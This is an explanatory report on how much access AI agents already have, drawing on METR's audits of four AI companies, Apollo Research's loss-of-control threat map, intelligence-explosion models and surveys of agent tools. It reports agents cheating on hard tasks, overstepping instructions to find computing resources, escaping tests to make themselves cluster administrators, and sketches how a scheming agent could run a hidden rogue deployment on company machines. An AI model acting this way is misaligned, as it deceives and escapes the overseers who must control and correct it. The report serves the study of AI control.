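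AISI and OpenAI are both adding monitoring that works during tests. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule addresses the failure in June, when people saw the warning and let the test continue. It will work only if staff are willing to interrupt expensive research for alerts that often turn out to be harmless.

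Tighter restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face used Anthropic's models to help respond to the attack, their safety filters blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but the next victim may not have that kind of access when an attack begins.

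OpenAI also says it is adding more controls on access to model weights, but it does not describe them. RAND's 2024 recommendations would be a reasonable standard for judging them.

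## Audits and surveys: the access models have already been given

Most laboratory tests measure what a model could do with access it does not normally have. But many models in use already have wide access, because a company, a customer or an attacker gave it to them. The best public evidence of how much access they have comes from METR's audits of AI companies and from surveys of the tools that programmers build for agents.

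### Agents inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then agreed with that company on which non-public facts could appear in the public report on all four.

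METR investigated whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, and how hard one would be to find and stop. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Means corresponds to capability, and opportunity depends largely on access.

On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to break into METR's own infrastructure. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress, such as when rewriting a program or looking for security flaws. They finished some projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They also did no better at making money than the agents in the business trials.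 In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Robert Wiblin recounts that Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

The evidence on motive comes mainly from cheating. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. On a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, it was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Agents often work with a limited budget, which gives them a routine reason to look for more computing power. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The evidence therefore supports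 a motive for small, opportunistic grabs much better than a motive for taking over a company.

An AI agent usually has the permissions of the employee it works for, which can include the right to start jobs on the company's cloud computers. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and found that an agent might obtain enough unsupervised computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he identified. Rein also estimated that the company would catch such a model within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything important takes many actions. Staff could then undo most of what it had done.

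METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" and says models have all three at all four companies. METR's wording is safer, because METR inferred the possibility from tests, past incidents and information from the companies.

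METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests made themselves administrators of one of its research clusters, which is consistent with that forecast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. But METR's reassurance in the spring rested on the agents' poor stealth and judgement, which may be improving more slowly than these research skills.

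### What an internal rogue deployment needs

An escaped model has to get through several gates that do not stand in the way of an agent inside the company.

| Requirement | Escaped model | Rogue deployment inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Has to copy them out | Can send requests to a copy the company already runs |
| Hardware | Has to rent it or break into it | Starts jobs on the company's machines |
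| Money | Has to earn or steal it | The company pays the bills |
| Permissions | Starts with none | Inherits an employee's |
| Staying in operation | Has to keep outside hosts from stopping it | Has to keep the company from noticing |

Protecting the weights does little to prevent this. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve any access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule as of May 2026, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Such a rule makes self-exfiltration harder, but an agent can use the model without access to the weights.

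The limits that matter here are on permissions and computing power. A company can give agents their own accounts, with fewer rights than the employees they work for, and limit how much computing power each account can use without someone checking. Both measures slow the work down. Wiblin says, without giving figures, that most people who use agents at technology companies get more done by letting them act without asking for approval, and so they do.

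The company has a large advantage over the owners of scattered rented servers because it controls every machine involved and can switch them off. Its chips are also in demand, so a growing rogue deployment would take computing power that researchers wanted, and one of them might look for the missing capacity. A deployment of one or two copies would be much easier to miss, but could also do less.

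In its August risk report, Anthropic also judged that a misaligned model was less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company.

### How independent the audits were

METR let any company leave the project without telling the public until that company had approved non-public information for the report, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the four that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole.

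Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commenting on METR's summary objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

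METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its reviews at Anthropic that autumn cover only one company, but they illustrate how hard it is to get both access and openness. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its internal data. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors.

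### Agents that help build the next model

The November assessment concerns another kind of access AI companies have already granted, the chance to work on AI research and development (R&D). Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how a misaligned system that helps develop its successors could pass its misalignment on to them, and how people might lose control of the more capable systems that result.

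The map covers only paths in which the AI system carries out the harmful actions itself. It applies to a system that meets three conditions: its developer uses it for AI research, it is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developer does not share. The first condition concerns access, and the leading companies say publicly that they already meet it. The second is quickly becoming true. The third is the least certain, and Apollo Research points out that it is also hard to test, because a scheming system would by definition hide its intentions.

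AI research also differs from other ways of gaining access. Obtaining a password or a server gives a model more access without changing what it can do with any given level of access. A model that improves its successor increases what the successor can do with the same access. Anyone who later connects the successor to a network or a bank account then gives that access to a more capable system, even if nobody has loosened any permissions.

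*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. The METR team reviewed internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the increase. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

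The estimate of a doubling is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks models do best.

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold that is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the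 threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### Whether scarce computing power would slow research

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI research needs ever more chips. Agents can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but the experiments still have to run on a cluster, so faster preparation mostly makes the queue for hardware longer. If this is right, whoever allocates the chips can slow the research down.

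Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the opposite possibility, in which better software alone keeps speeding up progress. A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that every time the total amount of research ever done doubles, AI software becomes twice as good *r* times over. Suppose also that research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the software. Then each doubling of software quality takes

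2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long and progress fades. O’Shei's objection applies to the second assumption, because software that is twice as good does not double the speed of research if the researchers are waiting for chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more detailed model to estimate the chance of self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to become more efficient, getting more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. Rapid progress on one requirement cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Based on recent data, Tadepalli judges that progress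 on the first is probably fast enough and that progress on efficiency is "on the knife-edge". The acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it does.

Some improvements pay off only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the case of automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Such researchers might test this kind of method and discard it. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure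 their progress every few months and their computing power does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. That is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration so far, but that doesn't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

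Scarce chips would limit a rogue deployment. With computing power for about one copy of a model, it could not run many experiments that matter for frontier models. An agent doing the research its company assigned has far more computing power. A misaligned agent that wanted to influence the next model would therefore have little reason to hide on spare machines when it could continue its assigned research.

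### Tools that customers connect to agents

Outside the AI companies, an agent's access depends on the tools its deployer connects. Many of these tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools. A public library's server might let an agent look up a borrower's loans, change a return date or cancel a fine.

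The UK AI Security Institute classified over 1,000 finance-related MCP servers by how much autonomy they gave an agent. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let agents carry out transactions such as transfers and trades, rather than only read or analyse data. The sharpest rise came between June and July 2025. The institute relied on public descriptions of the servers and did not check that they worked as described.

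A larger survey, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers up to February 2026. It divides them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting. In the library example, looking up a loan is perceiving and cancelling a fine is acting.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for servers from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
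| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can execute payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold in 13 months, roughly in step with the number of public tools of all kinds, which rose about 36-fold. The shift from reading to acting is better evidence that deployers are granting wider access, because it is a change in proportions.

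General-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser, make permissions harder to set. A deployer who connects a tool for changing return dates knows what the agent can do with it, but connecting a browser allows whatever a browser can do, which may include making payments. Servers that let an agent act accounted for 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers, whichever tool the agent uses.

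Models are also helping to write the tools that extend their own access. A person still has to install each tool, but the effort of writing software used to limit how many existed. The 62% figure counts servers with at least one visible trace of AI use. It could be too low because AI use doesn't always leave visible traces, but some of the servers it counts may be mostly human work.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. These figures don't show how often agents used the tools afterwards, and they exclude private tools. Most of the access is fairly ordinary. Software and IT tools account for 67% of the total, and most action tools support work of medium importance, such as administering computer systems.

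In a survey of deployers that Stein cites, 68% typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This seems to conflict with Wiblin's remark that most people at technology companies let agents run without approval, unless the two describe different users. A company that provides an agent to its customers has more reason to be careful than a programmer working alone.

An agent can do damage with the access it already has, even without bad intentions. Stein mentions deployed agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

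### Open-weight models and the people who run them

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes its deployer. How much this matters depends on how far these models lag behind the best closed ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's late-2025 range of four to eight months combines a gap of four months on a general index of eight benchmarks with a gap of at most eight months on METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. The institute suggests that the two gaps may differ because developers tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or because these models struggle more with long tasks. If open models do struggle more with long tasks, the longer gap is the better guide to what an open-weight agent can do by itself. In summer 2026, the institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber skills.

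A constant lag in months can conceal a large difference in skill when progress is fast. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind can complete tasks

2^(−*L*/*d*)

times as long. With the institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, a lag of four to seven months means tasks between about a third and just over half as long. The institute put the best closed models at about 14 hours with a large token budget, so open-weight models would manage roughly 5 to 8. The strongest closed models have beaten that trend, so the real difference may be larger. But a model that can complete several hours of skilled work is useful to a criminal even if a better one exists.

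People have already used agents in attacks. Stein cites cyber espionage in 2025 that used general-purpose tools for running code. Criminals have also manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Deployers had already given those agents the access the criminals wanted.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model supplies the internet connection, the computing power and the choice of victim, so the model does not have to obtain them. The only access it still needs is a way into the victim's systems, which the victim can often block by installing updates and protecting passwords.
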